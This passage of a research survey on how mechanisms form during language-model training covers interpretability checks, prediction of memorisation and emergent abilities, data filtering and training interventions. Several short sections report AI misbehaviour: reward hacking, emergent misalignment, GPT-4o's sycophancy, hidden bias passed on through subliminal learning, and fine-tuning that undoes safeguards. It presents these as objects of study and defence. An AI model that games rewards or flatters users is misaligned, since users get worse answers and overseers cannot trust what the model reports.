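A positive λ discourages the structure. Setting λ back to zero during training allows it to form, so the researchers could delay its onset. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical abilities, but models trained with it only briefly at the start ended up better than models trained without it.

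The structure therefore seems to be necessary for BERT's grammar, but it also competes with other useful strategies early in training. Ablating these heads in the finished model could have shown that the model had come to depend on them, but not that delaying them slightly would produce a better model. However, because grammatically related words are often close together, the penalty may also have made it harder for the model to use nearby words in general.

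### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

A useful check on an interpretability method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Saliency maps, one such method, highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and watched how the maps changed.

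Some methods produced maps that changed as expected, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still outlined the object after much of the network had been randomized. These outlines traced edges in the image, much as a simple edge detector would. People found the maps convincing because they could see the object in them, but the maps showed little about what the network had learned.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. They then had a language model describe the features and predict when they would be active. The features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

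An autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even in a transformer with random weights, because the transformer still turns the same token into similar activations each time. Features from trained models can still be meaningful, and some of them affect behaviour when researchers change them. But a good interpretability score is not evidence that training created a feature or that the model uses it.

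Probes need the same kind of check, and public checkpoint suites make it easy. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, compared their probes with probes fitted to the same models at step 0, before the models had been trained.

### Forking a training run

Comparing runs with different seeds shows that they can differ, but not when the difference arose. To find out, researchers can fork a run by copying a checkpoint and training both copies further with the data in different orders. If copies made at step 1,000 often end up with different mechanisms, but copies made at step 5,000 always end up with the same one, then training settled the outcome between those steps.

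Linear mode connectivity offers a way to compare the resulting networks without first identifying their mechanisms. If the final weights are A and B, researchers test the networks along the straight line between them:

weights(t) = (1 − t)·A + t·B, for t from 0 to 1

If the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights rises well above its values at the two ends, there is a barrier. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) copied partly trained image classifiers and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. Barriers stopped appearing between the copies if the split came after about 3% of training for a small network, or about 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. From then on, the order of the data did not determine which connected region of low loss the network would reach.

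Barriers sometimes correspond to different ways of solving a task. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned many copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored similarly on ordinary test questions, but some relied on the two sentences sharing words and others were more sensitive to syntax. Barriers were low between copies with the same strategy and higher between copies with different ones.

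But a barrier does not prove that two networks use different mechanisms. Suppose a network calculates the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two ReLU units with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units leaves the mechanism unchanged. Yet halfway between the original and swapped networks, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. Researchers can try to match up the units before comparing two networks, although this is difficult in large models.

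The absence of a barrier does not prove that the mechanisms are the same, either. A model might choose a verb by calculating w₁ × (number of the subject) + w₂ × (number of the nearest noun), with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. If the two nouns always agree in the training data, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line between them work perfectly. For *the keys to the cabinet*, however, (1, 0) gives *are* and (0, 1) gives *is*. Whether there is a barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss.

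### Which kinds of finding recur

Whether a mechanism recurs depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks when two models have the same circuit. They might share an algorithm but divide the work among their attention heads differently. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who average over seeds treat the differences between runs as noise, often without saying so.

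Whether two networks use the same algorithm can depend on how much detail the description includes. The modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied all added by rotation, though each used its own set of frequencies. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that changes to the architecture could lead to another method, which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. Both methods place numbers on circles, so "the network represents numbers on circles" is true of more networks than "the network adds angles".

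The best-supported claims about language models are at an intermediate level of detail: the order in which abilities appear, the kinds of attention head that form, and the main steps of simple algorithms. These findings have recurred across checkpoints and several model sizes, and in some cases across random seeds. Claims that a particular head, neuron or autoencoder feature performs a task have been much less stable, as have claims about which rule a model follows when the only evidence comes from data on which several rules give the same answer.

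A finding about a particular head can still help researchers monitor or edit the model they studied. But they should test the finding again after any further training, since a different head may now perform that function instead.

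## Can knowledge of how mechanisms form be used to predict or shape a model?

Abilities appear in a similar order in many training runs, and similar kinds of attention head form. Developers could in principle make use of such regularities before a model is finished. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of how well they can do this:

- Predict: forecast a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
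- Intervene: notice that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it.
- Design: choose the properties first, then construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Successfully predicting or shaping a model does not prove that anyone understands how its mechanisms form. A curve fitted to past runs can give good predictions, and a search through many training recipes can find one that works, without anyone knowing why. So far, most of the methods with the best evidence in larger models require little knowledge of how mechanisms form.

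### Which texts will a model memorise?

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains personal information. Before paying for a large training run, a developer would like to know whether the model will memorise a particular text. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested two cheaper ways to predict this, using either what a smaller model had memorised or what the same model had memorised partway through training. The paper counted a text as memorised if a model given 32 tokens of it produced exactly the next 32.

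Precision is the share of texts flagged by a forecast that the final model memorises, and recall is the share of texts memorised by the final model that the forecast flagged. Recall matters more here because a missed text means paying for a large model that leaks it, while a false alarm means abandoning a cheap trial model. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicted which texts Pythia-12B would memorise with 95.6% precision but only 19.7% recall. If the large model memorised 1,000 texts, the small one would flag about 206, of which 197 would be correct, and miss 803.

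Better recall required much of the compute needed to train the final model. A finished 6.9-billion-parameter model, which takes nearly 60% of the compute of the 12-billion one, had a recall of 79.5%. A checkpoint of the larger model trained with similar compute had a recall of 71.1%, though this test covered only text from early in training. Biderman and colleagues nevertheless write in *Position* that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models do. They may have been thinking of an early draft of *Emergent and Predictable Memorization*, in which a coding error had inflated the recall of checkpoints.

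Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at why a model memorises some texts and not others. They split the effect of each training update on a text's loss into three factors:

fall in loss = sensitivity × size of the update × alignment

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the text reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment is 1 if the update points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and −1 if it points the opposite way. If the sensitivity is 2, the update size is 0.1 and the alignment is 0.5, the loss falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

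Memorised texts were well aligned with the updates they caused. Those that occurred more than five times in the training data were also negatively aligned with the updates from other text, so the model kept partly forgetting them and repetition was necessary for it to memorise them. Other text hardly disturbed the memorised texts that occurred five times or fewer.

These measurements improved early predictions of which texts the model would memorise. At step 10,000 of 143,000, a simple classifier using only each text's loss classified about 77.3% of the texts correctly for Pythia-6.9B. Adding the three factors raised this to about 88.3%. But the test used only 128 texts, half of them memorised, and memorised texts are much rarer in real training data. The classifier was also trained on labels from the finished model, which a developer would not have in advance. Eichin and colleagues consider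 it infeasible to compute the factors for a whole training set.

### When will an ability appear?

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, it is hard to predict how much larger a model must be to do better. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, approached this problem by fine-tuning the existing models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in models that would otherwise lack it, and more fine-tuning examples make it appear in even weaker models. The team measured this shift and extrapolated from it to predict when the ability would appear in models given only a few examples in their prompt.

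They describe a model's score with

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, and A is how fast the score rises after that. The "emergence law" describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k·(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

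Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead they could predict. The law worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and up to 3.9 times as much on school mathematics problems. On the other two tasks, it worked only up to about twice as much. OpenAI had predicted scores across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for abilities that smaller models already showed.

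The researchers made these predictions when the larger models already existed. They also made one forecast for a model that did not exist, predicting that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so checking this would require training a larger one on the same data.

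The emergence law predicts successfully but doesn't explain why its predictions hold. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a mechanism or brings out one the model already has. If developers knew which, they might be able to judge when the law will fail, for instance on a new architecture.

### Warnings found after the fact

Progress measures, like those for modular addition, can rise long before test scores do, so they might serve as early warnings. But Barez and colleagues concluded in their survey that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, because researchers derived the measure from the finished mechanism and then applied it to earlier checkpoints of the same run.

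A warning sign chosen after a training run has finished can look more reliable than it is. A researcher who tries a hundred internal measurements on a finished run will probably find a few that changed shortly before the ability appeared, even if some did so by chance. And someone who studies only runs in which the ability appeared can't learn how often the same signal gives a false alarm. To make a prediction, the researcher has to choose the signal, the threshold and the expected outcome before seeing the result.

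Researchers have made a few advance predictions about small networks. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, and in the 2026 work on patterning, described below, researchers predicted how new training data would change a model before anyone had trained on it. The survey describes forecasting as underdeveloped for abilities that matter to safety.

According to Barez and colleagues, features related to a model's persona predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Another study predicted reward hacking during fine-tuning, where a model finds ways to score well in training while its answers get worse for users. Given one case that later led to reward hacking and one that did not, its predictor would rank the first as riskier about 82% of the time. The predictor's inputs included how varied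 the model's outputs were and how far the model had drifted from its starting point, so it did not depend on identifying a mechanism.

### Correcting a run in progress

To intervene reliably, developers would need to connect several steps. Barez and colleagues propose a loop of setting an acceptable range for some quantity in advance, monitoring it at successive checkpoints, changing the training if it leaves that range, and then checking that the problem has gone and stays away. They know of no published system that does all this at scale.

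Persona vectors come closest, though only for fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure derives the vector from a written description of the trait. Developers can then use it at three points:

- Before fine-tuning, they can measure how strongly each training example points along the vector and remove those likely to teach the trait.
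- During fine-tuning, they can monitor the model's movement along the vector, which correlates strongly with changes in its personality.
- They can also add the vector to the activations while the model trains, which limits how much of the trait it acquires.

Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training is meant to keep the model from acquiring that trait. Because the vector already produces the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it, and developers stop adding the vector once training is over.

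Looking inside the model helps here, because developers have to know which direction to watch, though not how training produced it. The survey gives no effect sizes or costs, so it is harder to say whether the method beats ordinary trial and error, such as testing the model's behaviour at each checkpoint and discarding bad data.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-tested attempt to design a model's properties, and one of the simplest. It trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The filter used a list of keywords to flag documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The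 filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after training, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about it. They could still use the information if it was in the prompt, and combining fine-tuning with such prompts overcame every defence the researchers tried.

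Filtering did not require knowledge of any mechanism. It works because a model has trouble recalling information missing from its training data, and trial and error would have been enough to discover that it works. But trial and error has been less successful with closely related problems. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

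They also trained models on documents with false information about the subject, expecting this to suppress what the models knew. But fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better. They note that hardly anyone has studied what ignorance looks like inside a model.

A follow-up that filters individual tokens used interpretability more directly. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to label unwanted tokens, then trained efficient classifiers on the labels. Barez and colleagues report that this removed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents did, and that it worked better in larger models.

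### Side effects of changing the data

In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, deleting personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's about 7.5-fold. Whether a model memorises a text depends partly on similar texts elsewhere in the data, so checking that the deleted text is gone isn't enough to judge a deletion.

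Filters can also miss data that passes on a bias. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a hidden bias from it, even if the output is just sequences of numbers. Someone reading the sequences for objectionable content would find nothing to remove. Researchers have since traced the transfer to a small set of tokens and found that it depends on the model's early layers. Because the meaning of the data doesn't reveal the bias, knowledge of the mechanism might eventually lead to a better filter.

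### Giving knowledge a place of its own

Gradient routing leaves the data alone and restricts which weights can learn from it. For each weight, the usual update becomes

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m × gradient

where m is 1 if the weight may learn from the current text and 0 if it may not. If m is 0 outside a chosen region whenever the text is about a certain topic, the model has to store what it learns about that topic inside the region. Developers can later switch the region off.

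Barez and colleagues point out that gradient routing does not make a model safer by itself, but makes later interventions cleaner. They see it as a successor to the smeared keys that changed when induction heads formed. In both cases, researchers used knowledge of how training builds a mechanism to influence where or when it would form. Gradient routing relies only on the general principle that training does not update a weight that receives no gradient, but someone has to decide before training which texts belong to the topic. The survey does not cover how completely the method confines an ability or what drawbacks it has.

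### Logic before language

Other attempts at design start with a guess about which mechanisms would be useful. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before any ordinary text. They reasoned that logical derivations and natural language both require a model to track variables and relations over long distances.

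After 100 billion tokens of English, the model averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model without the logic training. It reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the other model. Its perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, improved by only about 1% on ordinary text. The choice of tasks may have favoured the method, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one model with special early training reached 80%.

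The researchers examined the model's internals afterwards and found that its activations varied along fewer directions. They had a reason to expect that logic would help, but they did not choose the data by calculating which mechanism it would produce. They still had to compare several kinds of data. A model trained first on procedures such as sorting, which might also seem a sensible preparation, reached 76.8%, slightly below the model with no preparation.

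### Calculating the data from the desired mechanism

Patterning tries to replace such guesses with a calculation. In a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) described the idea behind it, that training data determines a model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start with a desired structure and calculate which data would produce it.

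They use susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. Suppose two circuits respond like this:

| | One unit more repeated phrases | One unit more code |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | +2 | +1 |
| Circuit B | 0 | +1 |

To strengthen circuit B by 1 without affecting circuit A, we should add one unit of code and remove half a unit of repeated phrases. In general, if χ is the table of responses,

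change in data = χ⁺ × desired change in structure

where χ⁺ is the table's pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that does the job.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities measured in a trained model to pick out the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then trained new models with those tokens weighted more or less heavily in the loss. When the weight was zero, induction heads hardly formed. When it was four times the usual value, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of one or two. Suppressing induction also changed how the models responded to numbers and parts of words.

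This confirms that the calculation can work, but simpler methods would probably have given much the same result. Most of the selected tokens completed a repeated pair, and Aoyama and colleagues had already shown, without using susceptibilities, that induction heads depend on reliable repetition.

A more demanding test used the parentheses task, in which models learn either to check nesting or just to count. Both rules fit the training data, so in theory training should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's, and found two useful kinds. Strings like `(())))` are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and should push models towards counting. Strings like `))()()` have nearly equal numbers of each parenthesis but often close before they open,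 and should push models towards nesting. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data gave no direct evidence for either rule.

They trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. With the original data, the models' answers matched the nesting rule 31% of the time on average. This fell to 0.4% with more strings of the first kind and rose to 49.7% with more of the second. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but the second did not happen for the predicted reason. The added strings were supposed to raise the counting rule's LLC, but they lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered the nesting rule's more.

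Of all these methods, patterning makes the most use of a theory of how mechanisms form, and it found influential strings that a person might not have thought of. On this task, though, it is easier to teach nesting by adding strings like `())(` to the training data and labeling them invalid. Patterning would be more valuable where developers do not know on which inputs two mechanisms would disagree. But to find its strings, it needed trained models that already followed each rule, and developers of a large model may not have examples of both the mechanism they want and the one they want to avoid. Estimating susceptibilities also takes a lot of compute, and Wang and Murfet have so far changed the data only at the start of training, not in response to what a model is learning.

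## Must behaviour be explained through mechanisms and their history?

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous biology out of a model without finding the mechanism that stores such facts, and Snell and colleagues predicted test scores without knowing how the abilities form. If people can predict and change behaviour this way, it is not obvious what knowledge of mechanisms, or of their history, adds to an explanation. Researchers who argue about this are often defending different claims:

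- The mechanism claim: nobody has explained a behaviour until they have found the internal mechanism that produces it.
- The history claim: nobody has explained a behaviour until they know how training led to it.
- The order claim: one kind of study has to come before the others, because the others depend on its results.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Kinds of explanation in biology and vision research

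Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began flying south on the night of 25 August. A cold air mass had arrived that day, and the days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave. Mayr called these proximate causes, because they act on the individual bird. The warbler also eats insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter, and its species has evolved to respond to signals that a screech owl nesting nearby ignores. These are ultimate causes, which arose through a history of natural selection.

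Mayr thought that a complete understanding requires both proximate and ultimate causes, and that biologists often argue because each side means a different one. For example, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any age. Both can be right, since the gland triggers the growth and natural selection explains why tadpoles respond to it.

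In Mayr's terms, the proximate causes of a language model's output are the prompt and the computation that follows. Biderman and colleagues borrow his term "ultimate cause" for the training process, and write in *Position* that most mechanistic interpretability neglects this cause of the structures it finds. The analogy with evolution is loose, because evolution changes populations over generations, whereas training changes one network, more like the way growing up changes one animal.

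Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of Ethology*, distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it is for, and how it evolved. The second and fourth questions concern different kinds of history. A training run is closest to development. The nearest thing to evolution may be the way developers keep the architectures and training methods that worked and drop the rest.

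The neuroscientist David Marr drew a different distinction, between three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 is a convenient example:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why. Here, it is the sum of two numbers modulo 113.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the information and what steps it takes. The network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.
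- The implementation level covers the physical parts, or in this case the attention heads and neurons, that carry out the steps.

Marr's levels are not fully independent. Marr (1982) wrote in *Vision* that the computational theory depends only on the task, but that the algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Interpretability researchers use "mechanism" to cover both the algorithm and its implementation. None of Marr's levels includes the system's history.

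### Saphra's argument for studying history

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at finished models can easily mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis. She compares this to Europeans' old belief that a bird was honoured to host a cuckoo's egg in its nest. People recognised that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird only once they took an evolutionary view.

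Saphra observes that people readily find a purpose for any structure they can interpret. But training can leave a structure in place for other reasons. It may have lost its function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had one. It may also have mattered only because something else had to develop from it. Image classifiers, for example, contain selective neurons left over from early training. A finished model may look much the same in all these cases, so Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

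Saphra argues that ablating a structure may not show whether the model needs it, because ablation puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, and it may behave erratically for that reason alone. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model worse at French. That could happen simply because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training.

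However, timing alone is weak evidence. Trott found that in the smallest Pythia model he tested, some heads began attending from *lamb* to *marinated* around step 1,000, as the model started to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. But induction heads and most of the features that researchers have tracked in Pythia also begin to form around then. Ablation gave better evidence. Removing the heads impaired the ability at later checkpoints but made no difference before the model had acquired it, as one would expect if the model used these heads to distinguish meanings.

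One of Saphra's own examples shows when training history is necessary. Juneja and colleagues, including Saphra, found that their copies of BERT fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions of low loss. But the models in one cluster might only have been slower, and might have joined the other with more training. They could not rule this out from the final weights. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly connected to it over time, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

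In that case the claim was about training, so testing it required checkpoints. Saphra accepts that other claims can be tested without them. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution, and researchers can establish that a neuron responds to some property by studying only the finished model. The essay therefore supports using history to check explanations, which is a weaker position than the history claim. In the interview, Saphra comes closer to the full claim, saying that people who do not understand a model's origins do not understand "why anything works".

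### A standard taken from Kuhn

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, ask what a science of AI would look like. They adapt their criteria for a good theory from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Such a theory makes accurate predictions, does not contradict itself and is consistent with other accepted theories. It also applies beyond the cases it was built for, needs few independent assumptions, and reveals new phenomena or connections.

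In their view, most AI research does not even produce theories that one could judge by this standard. Explaining why a model gave a certain answer is useful to a company that has to vouch for its product, but the explanation covers only one set of weights. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces.

They compare AI with early aviation, where designers adjusted wings by trial and error until aerodynamics made flight predictable. Their example of a fix without understanding is how OpenAI responded when its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for users who asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

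The argument makes a good case for general theories, but it does not show that only history can provide them. None of Kuhn's criteria concerns where a thing came from. Tigges and colleagues found the same three steps for completing a sentence with the right name in Pythia models of many sizes, and one could state that regularity without referring to training. A theory of training would add a reason to expect the same steps in the next model, or to expect an exception.

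Biderman and colleagues also hold that a theory must predict something, even though successful predictions do not prove understanding. Their example of a good prediction comes from Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth four decades later.

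Mayr did not think that explanation and prediction were so closely connected. He argued that natural selection explains a great deal but seldom allows reliable predictions of what will evolve. Even a simple experiment can have an unpredictable result. When two species of flour beetle shared a container of flour, one always displaced the other, but it was not always the same one. At 29°C and 70% humidity, one species won 55 times and the other 11. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also produce networks with different rules. A theory of training might explain the range of outcomes without predicting which one a particular run will reach.

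### Studying behaviour first

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that neuroscientists usually need to analyse a behaviour carefully before they can make sense of the neurons behind it. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours, so researchers cannot tell what a circuit is for from the circuit alone.

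Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along lines with various delays to a row of detectors, each of which responds only if both signals arrive at the same moment. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the detector whose left line is 0.1 milliseconds slower responds. Each detector therefore indicates a different direction.

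Researchers later largely confirmed this mechanism in owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that researchers would have recognised it from recordings alone, without first analysing the problem. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so analysing the problem was not enough to identify the mechanism either.

They also object to treating a successful intervention as an explanation. They point out that saying a circuit "is involved in" a behaviour only restates the experiment's result. Similarly, an ablation can show that an attention head matters for choosing between *is* and *are*, but without the right test sentences it can't show whether the head carries the subject's number or the nearest noun's.

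But behaviour may not show which mechanism produced it. Networks that add by rotation and networks that average positions on a circle both get their sums right, and researchers had to examine their internals to tell them apart. Sometimes internal measurements come before behavioural research, as when Wang and colleagues found signs of a multigram circuit that nobody had previously described. Krakauer and colleagues claim only that behavioural research comes first "for the most part".

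### When the tools fail on a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so it was easy to judge whether the methods had explained it correctly.

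Researchers removed transistors from a chip one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors help with simple operations such as addition, which a program may or may not need. The activity of other transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Reducing the chip's activity to a few patterns recovered its clock signal, but not how it processes information.

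These methods are closely related to ablation, probing and sparse autoencoders, so the experiment is a good reason to distrust a mechanism that is supported by only one of them. But it doesn't count against the mechanism claim, because Jonas and Kording judged the methods a failure for not revealing how the chip fetches, decodes and executes an instruction, which is a mechanism. The chip is a better counterexample to the history claim, since students learn how it works without studying how its designers arrived at it.

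Krakauer and colleagues object that the "behaviours" were ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. An engineer trying to copy the chip would first work out what it must do to run the games. Jonas and Kording agree that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed just one operation. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that performed only addition, and ablations helped to confirm a complete algorithm.

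### Explaining the recipe instead of the result

Perhaps researchers should explain a neural network through its architecture, objective and learning rule instead of its trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommend this approach in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointing out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand this code, but not the millions of weights it produces.

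They expect the weights to remain hard to understand because there may be no short description of what the weights do. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list would leave out rules that matter a lot. Most of what a capable network learns comes from the world, which is full of details that do not follow from rules, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

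This is a strong argument against expecting a short account of everything a large network does, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour at a time, which researchers have since done for some simple tasks in language models. Some networks also become simpler as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall when it groks.

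A more serious difficulty is that the same objective and learning rule can produce different results. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, models that shared both learned to make verbs agree with either the subject or the nearest noun, depending on their training sentences. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can grasp the full contents of a large dataset, so the training data, which made the difference here, is also the hardest part of the recipe to communicate. Even complete information may not be enough. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and all the training examples, and still leaves open what it would mean to understand them.

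### Explanations without any mechanism

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts (2025) recounts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). As far as the public knows, they did this without identifying a circuit.

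This is a good counterexample to the mechanism claim but a weaker one to the history claim, because the fix involved the model's training. The same is true of Huang and Cai's forecasts of sycophancy, which used earlier checkpoints but no known mechanism.

Potts still leaves a role for mechanisms. He would rely mainly on behavioural tests to assess a model's risks today, but he expects them to start failing as situations become more adversarial. A test only shows what a model does in the situations someone thought to try.

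### One wrong verb

To compare the kinds of explanation, consider again a toy model that chooses between *are* and *is* from the number of the subject, x₁, and that of the noun nearest the verb, x₂, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. It gives *are* the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

In every training sentence, the two nouns are both singular or both plural, as in *the keys to the cabinets*. Training raises the weight w₁ from 0.1 to 2.1 and the weight w₂ from 0.3 to 2.3. The trained model gives *are* a probability of 98.8% after *the keys to the cabinets*, but after *the keys to the cabinet* it gives the wrong verb, *is*, a probability of 55%.

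A behavioural explanation is that when one noun is singular and the other plural, the model slightly favours a verb that agrees with the nearest one. This correctly predicts that it will also prefer *are* after *the key to the cabinets*. With a few more tests, we could even work out the weights of a model this small. But in a large network, many different mechanisms could pass the same tests, and they might produce different outputs on an untested sentence.

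The mechanistic explanation is that w₂ exceeds w₁ by 0.2. The two weights are enough to calculate every output of the model and to see that lowering w₂ below 2.1 would correct the error. But they do not show why w₂ is larger. A reasonable guess is that the training sentences favoured the nearest noun.

The history shows that this guess is wrong. The two inputs were always equal, so the two weights received identical gradients and each rose by exactly 2. The difference of 0.2 therefore existed before training began. Another seed could just as easily have produced a model that gives more weight to the subject. More training on the same sentences would not remove the difference without something like weight decay, but each sentence with a plural subject and a singular nearest noun would raise w₁ and lower w₂.

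"History" here includes both the training recipe (the data, the objective and the learning rule) and the particular run, including its starting weights. The recipe explains why the model could end up with either preference, but only the run explains why it ended up with this one. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected this model in the actual run. The results can differ because later examples in a run have more influence.

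Real shortcuts are harder to trace, and researchers usually discover them through a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues cite 2019 work by Tom McCoy and co-authors on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored well on standard tests but relied on grammatical shortcuts, which the researchers found by writing test sentences on which the shortcuts fail.

### What each argument supports

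An explanation of behaviour does not always have to identify the mechanism. "The model learned to follow the nearest noun because that rule fitted every training sentence" can be true and useful even if nobody has found the circuit. Krakauer and colleagues quote Richard Dawkins making a similar point about genetics: biologists inferred its main principles from the traits of organisms long before they knew the structure of a gene. The best argument for looking inside a model is that behaviour alone cannot show which of two mechanisms it has if both would give the same answers on every available test. Behaviour therefore cannot show what the model will do on inputs where the two differ.

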